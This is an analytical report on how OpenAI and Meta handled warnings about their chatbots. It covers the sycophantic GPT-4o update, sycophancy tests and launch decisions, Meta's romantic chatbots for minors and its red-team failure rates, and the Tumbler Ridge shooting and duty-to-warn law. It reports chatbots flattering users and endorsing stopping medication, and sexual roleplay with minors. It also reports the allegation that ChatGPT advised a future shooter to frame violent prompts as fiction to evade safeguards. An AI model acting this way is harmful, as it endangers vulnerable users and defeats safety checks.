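OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality." In its release notes, OpenAI promised subtle changes that would make GPT-4o "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes."

Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one person jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential." Georgetown Law lists more serious replies that users reported, including one that endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. Another user wrote that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Some of these users may have been testing how far the chatbot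 would go, but a person in a real psychotic episode might have written the same thing.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room to find the cause, and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to conversations that users liked. They also decided to speed up a sycophancy test that was already in development, so someone at OpenAI had seen the need for one before HH.

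OpenAI acted quickly after users complained. But the problem with the update was unusually easy to catch, because it annoyed people who were well enough to recognise the flattery and make fun of it. If a model flattered only people who were losing touch with reality, far fewer users would complain, and some of those affected would be grateful.

### The return to a version that was also sycophantic

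OpenAI went back to GG, the version it had released on March 27. The company said GG's responses were "more balanced", which was probably true compared with HH. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the Times reports that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

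HH was fully available for about four days. GG then remained the default for another 100 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on August 7. OpenAI edited GG's system prompt, but the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that this has a more limited effect than further training. During those months the company was also working on better protection for vulnerable users. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, presented that work to staff in June.

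Of the people whose deaths are in the lawsuits, Adam Raine died on April 11, according to his parents, two weeks before HH came out. Alice Carrier died in July, more than two months after OpenAI withdrew it. If both were using the default model, the version in their last weeks was GG. OpenAI's admission about HH therefore probably doesn't cover the version either of them was using when they died.

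For those cases, the decision to keep GG may matter more than the decision to release HH. In April, OpenAI's only evidence that HH was sycophantic was its testers' impressions. By the time it restored GG, it had seen what sycophancy looked like in public and had traced the problem to its own training, and its chief executive thought GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI has never called that decision a mistake. It could argue that GG was much milder than HH and that hundreds of millions of people benefited from a more capable model. Outsiders would need sycophancy scores for HH, GG and the version before them to judge that argument, and OpenAI has not published any.

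### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI's two posts contained a long list of promised reforms. The table compares the main ones with what the company has published since.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launches | OpenAI published results for GPT-5, but no sycophancy score in its main safety results for GPT-5.4 or its report on the August 2026 update |
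| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even without a perfect measurement | OpenAI added tests for mental health and emotional reliance, but has released models that scored worse on them |
| Give hands-on testers more weight | No public record |
| Offer some new models to volunteers before launch | The release notes do not mention this |
| List the known limitations of each update | OpenAI did this for a voice update in June 2025, but not for the 2026 updates to its everyday model |
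| Let users choose among personalities | Available by November 2025 |

OpenAI has continued to monitor models after release. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because its automated tools detected more content that might break its rules. In March 2026 it changed its everyday model to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". These teasers were a milder form of the eagerness to keep people talking that testers had complained about in HH.

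### The sycophancy test and what it missed

OpenAI carried out its most specific promise within about three months. While training GPT-5, it scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal to discourage flattery directly. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's everyday model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

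These are large improvements, but OpenAI describes the test only briefly. It doesn't explain what a score of 0.052 means in practice, or whether it used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it did, some of GPT-5's improvement may come from learning what the scoring method rewards. Independent tests have also found that newer models reinforce delusions less often than GPT-4o, so at least some of the progress is real.

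OpenAI had fixed the sycophancy that embarrassed it in April, and GPT-5 scored low for it, but the model had related weaknesses in handling people in distress that OpenAI had no test to detect at launch. The company was still working out how to measure emotional dependence and mental distress. It later built those tests and ran them on a version of the model from August 15. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in deliberately difficult cases, this version followed OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance only 50.7 percent of the time. It did even worse on the mental health test. An update on October 3 raised the emotional reliance score to 97.6 percent.

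By November 2025, OpenAI had added the mental health and emotional reliance tests to its pre-launch safety review. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in early 2026, it also began testing with simulated users who react to the model's replies over a long conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Testers now check every reply instead of only the last one, which should catch more of the gradual harm that clinicians describe.

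None of this replaces a sycophancy test. The newer tests check whether a reply breaks OpenAI's rules on particular dangers, and a model could praise a ruinous business plan without breaking any of them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, criticises the mental health measures for this narrowness and sees no improvement on them in that model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that OpenAI gives almost no detail about its tests beyond the category names. OpenAI may still test every model for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't check whether the problem is returning without published scores.

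### Whether a bad result now stops a launch

In May 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." Since then, a worse score has not always stopped a launch.

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer. The everyday version's score for emotional reliance fell from 0.986 to 0.945, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*. The share of failures on these hard cases roughly quadrupled, from 1.4 to 5.5 percent. The next year, OpenAI described a decline in GPT-5.5 Instant's emotional reliance scores as not statistically significant, meaning it could have been due to chance.

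The August 2026 update is a closer parallel to HH because, as in April 2025, one check raised a concern and OpenAI relied instead on a trial with real users that looked fine. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 percent of replies from the new model for paying users broke the rules, compared with 3.3 percent for the model it replaced. This time OpenAI did call the worse result statistically significant. It released the model anyway because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

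This decision was easier to defend. The online experiments tested for harmful replies, not just for answers that people liked, so they could have confirmed the concern. The simulated conversations were intentionally hard, and the new model still did better on them than the version from May 2026, which broke the rules in 14.8 percent of its replies. OpenAI also published the bad result and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. But it did not say how large the experiments were. Conversations about self-harm are a tiny share of all conversations, and a small experiment could easily miss a threefold increase in bad replies to them.

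Some tests can now stop a model earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before OpenAI made it widely available to its own staff. The company introduced these tests after a security incident and was mainly worried about models acting on their own and exceeding their authority, rather than flattering lonely people.

Published reports can't show how often behaviour problems have blocked a launch, because a model that OpenAI never released would have no report. OpenAI may have quietly held back several versions like HH since 2025.

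### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and its other older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Surge AI reports that many users complained that GPT-5 was stiff, robotic and less personable than GPT-4o. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Refines GPT-5 After Backlash, Flags Faster Path to GPT-6*.

By then OpenAI's own test had given GPT-4o a sycophancy score nearly three times as high as that of GPT-5's everyday model. There is a reasonable case for letting adults pay for a model they prefer, as some staff had argued about Replika in 2020, but it is weakest for people who were attached to GPT-4o because it confirmed their delusions. Those people may have been among the users who most wanted it back.

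The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, more than nine months after it withdrew HH. Its notice grouped GPT-4o with several other old models and did not mention sycophancy.

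## Meta's chatbots for minors and the documents shown in the New Mexico case

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta made public some of the messages that employees wrote at the time, whereas most of what outsiders know about staff concerns at OpenAI comes from interviews and the company's own posts. The Meta messages are good evidence that child safety staff objected to some of the company's romantic chatbots and that employees pushed for parental controls, but weaker evidence for the accusation in the headlines that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, overruled them. Chatbots played only a small part in the judgment that the state eventually won.

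### How chatbots entered the case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram in December 2023, shortly before the company released its companion chatbots. His office had created decoy accounts of children aged 14 and under, and alleged that the accounts received sexually explicit images and posts without showing any interest in them (Poritz, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*, 2026).

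Almost two years later, the state asked for Meta's chatbot records as well. Meta argued in October 2025 that chatbots were irrelevant and outside the scope of the case. It also called the request "entirely infeasible" with two months of fact discovery left, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). The state won the dispute over the records at a hearing on November 7. Some of the messages it obtained became public on January 26, 2026, two weeks before opening statements.

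### What staff wrote in early 2024

The messages deal with two dangers, which later coverage often treated as one. Adults might have romantic conversations with chatbots playing children, and children might have romantic or sexual conversations with any chatbot.

In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating and marketing "U18 romantic AI's for adults" (chatbots that play romantic partners under 18) was not "advisable or defensible", according to a Reuters story on DZRH News. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block adults from creating such companions because "it sexualizes minors."

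Two of the people most responsible for children's safety at Meta objected in writing to a specific feature, gave a reason and agreed on what the company should do. Their warning was clearer than the one from OpenAI's testers, who said only that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt off.

In February an employee, whose name is blacked out, passed on Zuckerberg's views. According to this employee, Zuckerberg thought that Meta should block sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to use "U18 AIs for romance purposes." He reportedly agreed with Sinha and Davis on the question they had raised.

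A summary of a February 20 meeting is less favourable to Zuckerberg. According to the summary, he wanted Meta to talk about "general principles of choice and non-censorship," to be "less restrictive than proposed," and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex." Reuters doesn't describe what staff had proposed, so it's unclear whether the looser rules would also have applied to teenagers.

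In messages from March, two employees discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow people under 18 to use. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision."

The filing also contains an email from Nick Clegg, who ran global policy at Meta until early 2025. Clegg thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of them. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked, and he said a backlash was inevitable. The quoted part of his email is more about Meta's reputation than about harm to children.

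Meta released its companions in early 2024, so some of these messages may have come after the first launch. All the dated messages came before July 2024, when Meta gave the wider public access to AI Studio, a tool for creating personalised chatbots. Meta therefore had at least four months to act on those messages before that release.

### How strong the evidence against Zuckerberg is

In its filing, the state alleges that Zuckerberg was responsible for Meta's decision to reject its safety staff's advice and leave the chatbots without reasonable limits. The filing cites no message or memo that Zuckerberg wrote.

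Leaders of Meta's AI group told an employee that Zuckerberg had decided against parental controls, and the employee repeated this in a private message to a colleague. Managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument, so the leaders' claim may not be true. The employee had no obvious reason to make it up, however, and wrote the message almost two years before it became public. The message is strong evidence that staff asked for parental controls and that someone senior refused, and moderate evidence that the refusal came from Zuckerberg.

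Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture." He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not create underage ones for romance. Stone is right about underage characters, but the February message mentions "at least younger teens," which could allow explicit conversations with 16- and 17-year-olds.

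Stone's quoted reply doesn't mention parental controls. In another statement, reported in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Meta lists what it has since done for parents but doesn't deny that Zuckerberg rejected the controls in 2024. Meta has the rest of these conversations and could release them if they contradict this account, though its lawyers might have other reasons not to.

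In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters and engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for children and teenagers. If Zuckerberg had told staff by February 2024 to keep adults from having romances with underage characters, Meta was failing to enforce his instruction 14 months later. This failure would differ from the one the state alleges, but it would have exposed people to the same chatbots.

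### The rules Meta wrote for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." It defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. One example of an acceptable reply praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old.

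The document did bar chatbots from describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes, and from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also barred them from giving definitive medical advice, but it allowed them to produce false information, including about a living person's health, if they labelled it as untrue.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the rules, as did its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters flagged, and the company declined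 to provide the new version. A representative told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals rather than actual policy.

Neither explanation is very convincing. The document told people how to build and train the chatbots, so a contractor who found a hypothetical reply marked acceptable had good reason to treat similar replies as acceptable. If contractors used the document to rate answers during training, they could have taught the model to flirt with children. If the example was a mistake, it got past lawyers, engineers and an ethicist, which suggests that their review was poor. Still, people who approve a 200-page document may not read every example, so their approval doesn't prove that any particular executive endorsed this one.

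The standards are evidence of what Meta permitted, not of a warning. Reuters doesn't say when the passages about children first appeared, so we can't tell whether Meta's staff wrote them after Clegg's email or the exchange about parental controls. If they did, Meta would look considerably worse.

Meta had also heard concerns from outside the company. In a September letter, Senator Edward Markey (2025) reminded Zuckerberg that he had asked Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots. His 2023 letter warned that the company was "rushing out a product prematurely" and asked whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on younger users. He says Meta never answered that question. His warning was less specific than Sinha's, but it reached Meta months before the companions reached the public. Meta can't dispute receiving it, because one of its vice presidents wrote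 back in October 2023.

### The red-team results

The most striking number in the trial came from Meta's own testing. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified as an expert witness, discussed an internal report dated June 6, 2025 on red teaming of a chatbot product. A test counted as a failure when the chatbot violated Meta's own content policies. Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* gives the failure rates in three categories:

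| Category | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

McCoy told the court that the chatbot was "not something that I would want" minors to use, given how severe some of the conversations were.

Users could have been exposed to the product's failures only if Meta had released it. Axios first published its story before Meta had responded, and described the results as if they applied to Meta's chatbots in general. It also said that AI Studio had been open to the public since July 2024, 11 months before the date of the report. A reader would naturally conclude that teenagers were using a product that failed two-thirds of the time.

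Meta then said it had not released the tested product, and Axios changed its headline. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* still uses the original headline. Meta has an obvious interest in saying the product was unreleased, but its statement is the best evidence available. The judge's later ruling doesn't mention the test.

If Meta is right, the figures describe serious problems it found in a product it had not released, which is the purpose of red teaming. They would not show that Meta gave children a chatbot it knew to be dangerous. McCoy testified that such tests "should definitely" take place before a public release, and Meta says this one did.

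The results would still have given Meta a good reason to check the chatbots that teenagers were already using. Meta let teenagers keep using its AI characters for another seven months. Scores for the released versions on the same tests would be far more useful to a court than scores for an unreleased one. If Meta had such scores, bad ones would be the strongest evidence in the case, and Meta would have had a strong reason to show good ones to the jury.

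Red teamers try to make a chatbot misbehave, so a failure rate of 66.8 percent doesn't mean that two thirds of ordinary conversations went wrong. Axios doesn't report how many attempts the testers made. If they made 100 in each category, chance alone could account for the 12-point gap between the failure rates for child sexual exploitation and self-harm.

The rates may even be too low. The content standards probably still allowed romantic conversations with children when Meta's team wrote the report, because Meta didn't remove those passages until August. If testers scored replies against the standards, they would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child. Markey asked Zuckerberg whether red teamers used the document. The answer would make the 66.8 percent figure much easier to interpret.

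### The verdict

The jury had to decide whether Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law through deceptive or unconscionable trade practices. As in Kentucky's case against Character.AI, the outcome depended largely on whether the company's public statements matched what it knew. A lawyer for the state told jurors that "internally, Meta clearly knew that youth safety is not its corporate priority." Meta's lawyer replied that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards: "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone."

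On March 24, 2026, the jury found against Meta. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, according to New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The total was $375 million, less than a fifth of the $2 billion or more that Meta could have faced, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026).

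The jury found that Meta misled young people about its platforms. The court's account of the verdict doesn't connect any of the 75,000 violations to a chatbot, and the total doesn't show how much McCoy's testimony or the 2024 messages influenced the jurors.

### What the judge ordered

In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard a second phase of the case without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. On August 6, he ruled that it had. He compared the platforms to a factory and compared the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children to the factory's pollution.

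This ruling relied heavily on internal documents about social media, not chatbots. In a June 2019 test, Meta's staff found that teenagers made up 26 percent of the people that Instagram recommended to "groomers," adults who befriend children in order to abuse them. In an October 2020 chat, an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80 percent of the contacts between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. The public record has no measured results of this kind for Meta's released chatbots.

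One of the judge's 79 findings of fact concerns chatbots. He based it on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots for sexualised conversations. The ruling includes none of the messages from Sinha, Davis or Clegg and does not mention Zuckerberg's February meeting or the content standards.

Biedscheid also held Meta responsible because it was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that adolescents and others would misuse its chatbots. Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers get around its age checks and safety tools, yet he wrote that it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as intended. This reasoning didn't require proof that anyone had warned Zuckerberg. It also weakens the usual objection that red-team results are unrealistic, because teenagers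 also try to provoke bad responses from chatbots.

The judge ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. He also ordered it to stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. Thirty-one months earlier, Davis had wanted safety staff to push for a measure closely resembling the second order.

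The order has large gaps. It contains no chatbot rule on suicide or self-harm, although the tested product had failed more than half the time in that category. It also depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid thought federal privacy law limited the age checks he could require, so he largely adopted Meta's proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient." He rejected the state's request for a child safety monitor, and Meta will instead report on its own compliance twice a year. The order covers only New Mexico. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) notes that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures.

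Biedscheid also told Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treating young people. The state had wanted the fund to run for 15 years, but he allowed five, and he reduced the amount because other social media companies shared the blame. With the jury's penalty, the total came to $942 million. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so the total is less than six days' profit.

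Meta said it would appeal. Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years" and planned to ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime, Source NM reported. The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

In October 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico a much larger sum, $25 billion, in a separate case about privacy and content moderation on Facebook (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

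### What Meta has changed for teenagers

After the Reuters report in August 2025, Meta added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots. In October it announced that it would build parental controls for its AI characters. In January 2026, the week before the 2024 messages became public, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until a version with those controls was ready.

Meta's representative told Engadget that parents had "long been able to see" whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. But the employees in 2024 had asked for a way to turn the chatbots off, a much stronger protection. The table lists the concerns in the early messages and what followed.

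| Concern | When staff raised it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults creating underage romantic companions | January 2024 | Meta said in August 2025 that its policies banned sexualised roleplay between adults and minors; a judge ordered it to prevent such conversations in New Mexico in August 2026 |
| No way for parents to turn the chatbots off | By March 2024 | Meta announced parental controls in October 2025 |
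| Teenagers using companions mainly for sexual conversations | By early 2025 | Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters in January 2026 |

Meta can fairly say that suspending teenagers' access to the characters goes further than the parental controls its staff had requested. The delay in introducing those controls is harder to explain. Even if they were difficult to build, Meta could have suspended access while it worked on them, as it eventually did.

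The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for these changes. Meta announced the parental controls before the judge made it hand over its chatbot records, when it was already facing a backlash in Congress over the content standards. The suspension came later, when Meta knew what the state had obtained and the trial was about to begin.

The suspension is also temporary, and Meta's statement about it covers only AI characters, not Meta AI, the company's general assistant, which was subject to the same content standards. When the characters return, the New Mexico order would forbid romantic conversations with minors in that state if it survives the appeal. The order would not stop Meta from loosening its rules again in other states.

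## Warnings about particular users: the Tumbler Ridge shooting and similar cases

In June 2025, OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Unlike the warnings about GPT-4o and Meta's companions, the warning about her concerned a person rather than a product, and it came after release. Such warnings are hard to act on well, because very few people who write violent things to a chatbot go on to attack anyone.

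### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and wounded more than two dozen other people, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). She died by suicide.

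The previous June, she had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged her messages and passed them to staff. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, The Decoder reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the account and told no one outside the company.

According to DW, OpenAI confirmed that its abuse detection systems had identified the account, that it had banned the account in June, and that the activity had not met its threshold for telling the police. That threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others."

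According to the complaints against OpenAI, she told ChatGPT in spring 2025 that she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack and enjoyed the thought, but had not acted on it. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports other alleged exchanges in which she said she had access to guns and asked whether she should attack a shopping mall in Edmonton. The chatbot allegedly replied that it was taking her seriously but was "not calling the cops." The plaintiffs will need to show which messages came before the ban, because the staff who reviewed the account in June couldn't have seen later ones.

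In one exchange, ChatGPT allegedly told her that she was arming herself and that this was "not hypothetical." Language models often match the dramatic tone of a conversation, and ChatGPT would probably have given a novelist a similar reply, so this should not be taken as OpenAI's own assessment of the danger. But software can easily detect a reply like that, and it would have been a good reason for a person to look at the account.

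The attack came eight months after the ban, so management may have been right in June that it was not imminent. That suggests imminence was a poor test, whether or not management applied it correctly. It is a sensible test for deciding whether to send officers to a house tonight, but it works badly for a teenager who returns to the same idea for months, because the danger may be serious long before she sets a date.

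### Who wanted to tell the police

Mark Stacey, whose wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the educational assistant killed at the school, makes the strongest allegation about staff. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that his amended complaint, filed on December 8, 2026, alleges that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team recommended referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company rejected the recommendation twice. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province also alleges that leaders rejected an internal recommendation.

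OpenAI told Canadian officials in a February 26 letter that its reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning." That statement and the allegation could both be true, because an investigator could see no sign of an imminent attack and still want the police to know about a teenager who said she enjoyed thinking about one. If that is what happened, the staff and their managers may have disagreed about whether to follow the rule even though they agreed on the facts.

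There is good evidence that employees debated a referral, because the Journal reported it and OpenAI has never said that the decision was unanimous. The evidence for a formal recommendation and two rejections is weaker, since so far it consists of allegations. These allegations should be easy to check, because a team that investigates accounts keeps records, and discovery could show who recommended what, who refused and why.

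Stacey also alleges that concern for OpenAI's reputation and valuation influenced the decision. OpenAI denies this and says that Altman was not involved. Even a company that cared only about its reputation would have had a reason to report the user, because news that ChatGPT reports its users might drive some of them away, but news that OpenAI had known about a mass murderer was bound to be worse.

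### The second account

Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening another ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it found only after the police had named her publicly. About six months before the attack, after the ban, she allegedly asked the chatbot whether people would idolise her for carrying out a mass shooting. Stacey's complaint alleges that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards, and that it sent her its final message on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing."

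In a motion filed on December 6, OpenAI said in its defence that the model had declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and had urged her to seek professional help in over 500 messages. It also said that more than 10,000 messages did not refer to the school or to any plaintiff.

These numbers show that the safeguards often worked, but software that checks each message separately can refuse every dangerous request without alerting anyone to the person making them. Very few users can have had 1,800 prompts refused, so if a large share of the refusals came after the ban, counting refusals per account could have led OpenAI to her second account.

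Failing to notice that a user banned for violent content had returned on a second account may be a more serious failure than the decision in June. It is much harder to defend than a decision about whether to report someone who has violent fantasies, on which reasonable people can disagree. A ban by itself also does little for public safety, because the company can no longer see what a dangerous person is doing and has not told anyone else to watch.

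### How OpenAI changed its rules

CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI's policy already provided for human review of threats to others and, in extreme cases, a report to the police. In its February letter, OpenAI said it had made the criteria for referral more flexible. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company said it would refer the June account if it discovered it today. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian authorities and better detection of banned users who come back.

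Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the changes, but the company did not answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI loosened the criteria before the shooting, it had a chance to reconsider the accounts it had recently banned and evidently didn't reconsider this one. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company in March to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year.

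The statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is a significant concession, because it means that a workable rule could have covered her. It doesn't prove that the old rule was unreasonable, since anyone who rewrites a rule after a disaster will make sure it covers that disaster. The harder test is how many harmless people the new rule also covers.

In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, described the apology as "grossly insufficient" and had earlier called for a national threshold for reporting (Fortune, 2026). Such a threshold would at least take the choice away from a company with money at stake. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find but has no equivalent general rule for threats of violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort,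 2026) discusses how a legal framework could fill that gap.

### A stalking suit and the Florida State University shooting

The plaintiff in a California stalking lawsuit alleges that OpenAI deactivated a user's account for mass-casualty content, then restored it after human review. If this is accurate, a person overruled an automated flag. Human review is supposed to remove false alarms, but a reviewer who sees dozens of them for every real threat may come to expect the next one to be false.

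A stalking case also differs legally from a school shooting because a stalker usually has one particular victim, so a company that recognised the danger might be able to work out whom to warn. But content about mass casualties and the stalking of one person are different dangers, so the plaintiff would need to show that a careful review of the mass-casualty content would have revealed the stalking.

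A widow has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it had no means of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida has brought its own suit against the company.

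OpenAI can't make quite the same argument about Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had read some of the messages. But if courts punish only companies whose staff have seen a threat, companies have an incentive not to look for threats. Courts could reduce that incentive by also asking what a careful company would have noticed, but they would then have to decide how closely a company should watch its users.

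### When the law requires someone to warn

In American law, people generally have no duty to control another person's behaviour or to warn those whom that person might hurt. Someone who overhears a stranger planning a murder may be morally obliged to call the police but usually can't be sued for staying silent.

The main exception is for special relationships. A court may impose a duty on someone who has such a relationship with the dangerous person, as a jailer has with a prisoner, or with the potential victim, as a school has with its pupils.

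The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her.

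In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the circumstances, they might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take some other step.

Plaintiffs can argue that a chatbot company resembles a therapist in the ways that matter under *Tarasoff*. People tell ChatGPT things they tell no one else, and OpenAI has people who review the most alarming conversations. After such a review, the company may be the only party that knows of the danger and can easily report it. If its investigators recommended calling the police, the company had also come close to making the professional judgment that *Tarasoff* requires.

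OpenAI has strong arguments against applying *Tarasoff* to it. A therapist has professional training and treats one patient at a time, while OpenAI provides a general-purpose product to hundreds of millions of people. It doesn't diagnose them, and it usually can't question them, ask about their history or have them held in hospital. If *Tarasoff* applied to any company that receives confidences, it could also cover email providers and online forums.

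A later California case, *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), may help OpenAI even more. A county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents or the police, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. Under a California statute, therapists can be liable for failing to warn only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The focus on identifiable victims is probably why OpenAI stresses that thousands of messages never mentioned the school or the plaintiffs.

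The families could avoid much of this difficulty by suing over what ChatGPT did. The no-duty rule protects bystanders, and a company is more than a bystander if its product helped plan the attack. The amended complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar make a gun part and wrote elaborate mass-shooting scenarios for her. On that theory, the plaintiffs don't need a special relationship, but they must show that the help made a difference to the attack. In the Florida case, OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment. The widow responds that it can't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

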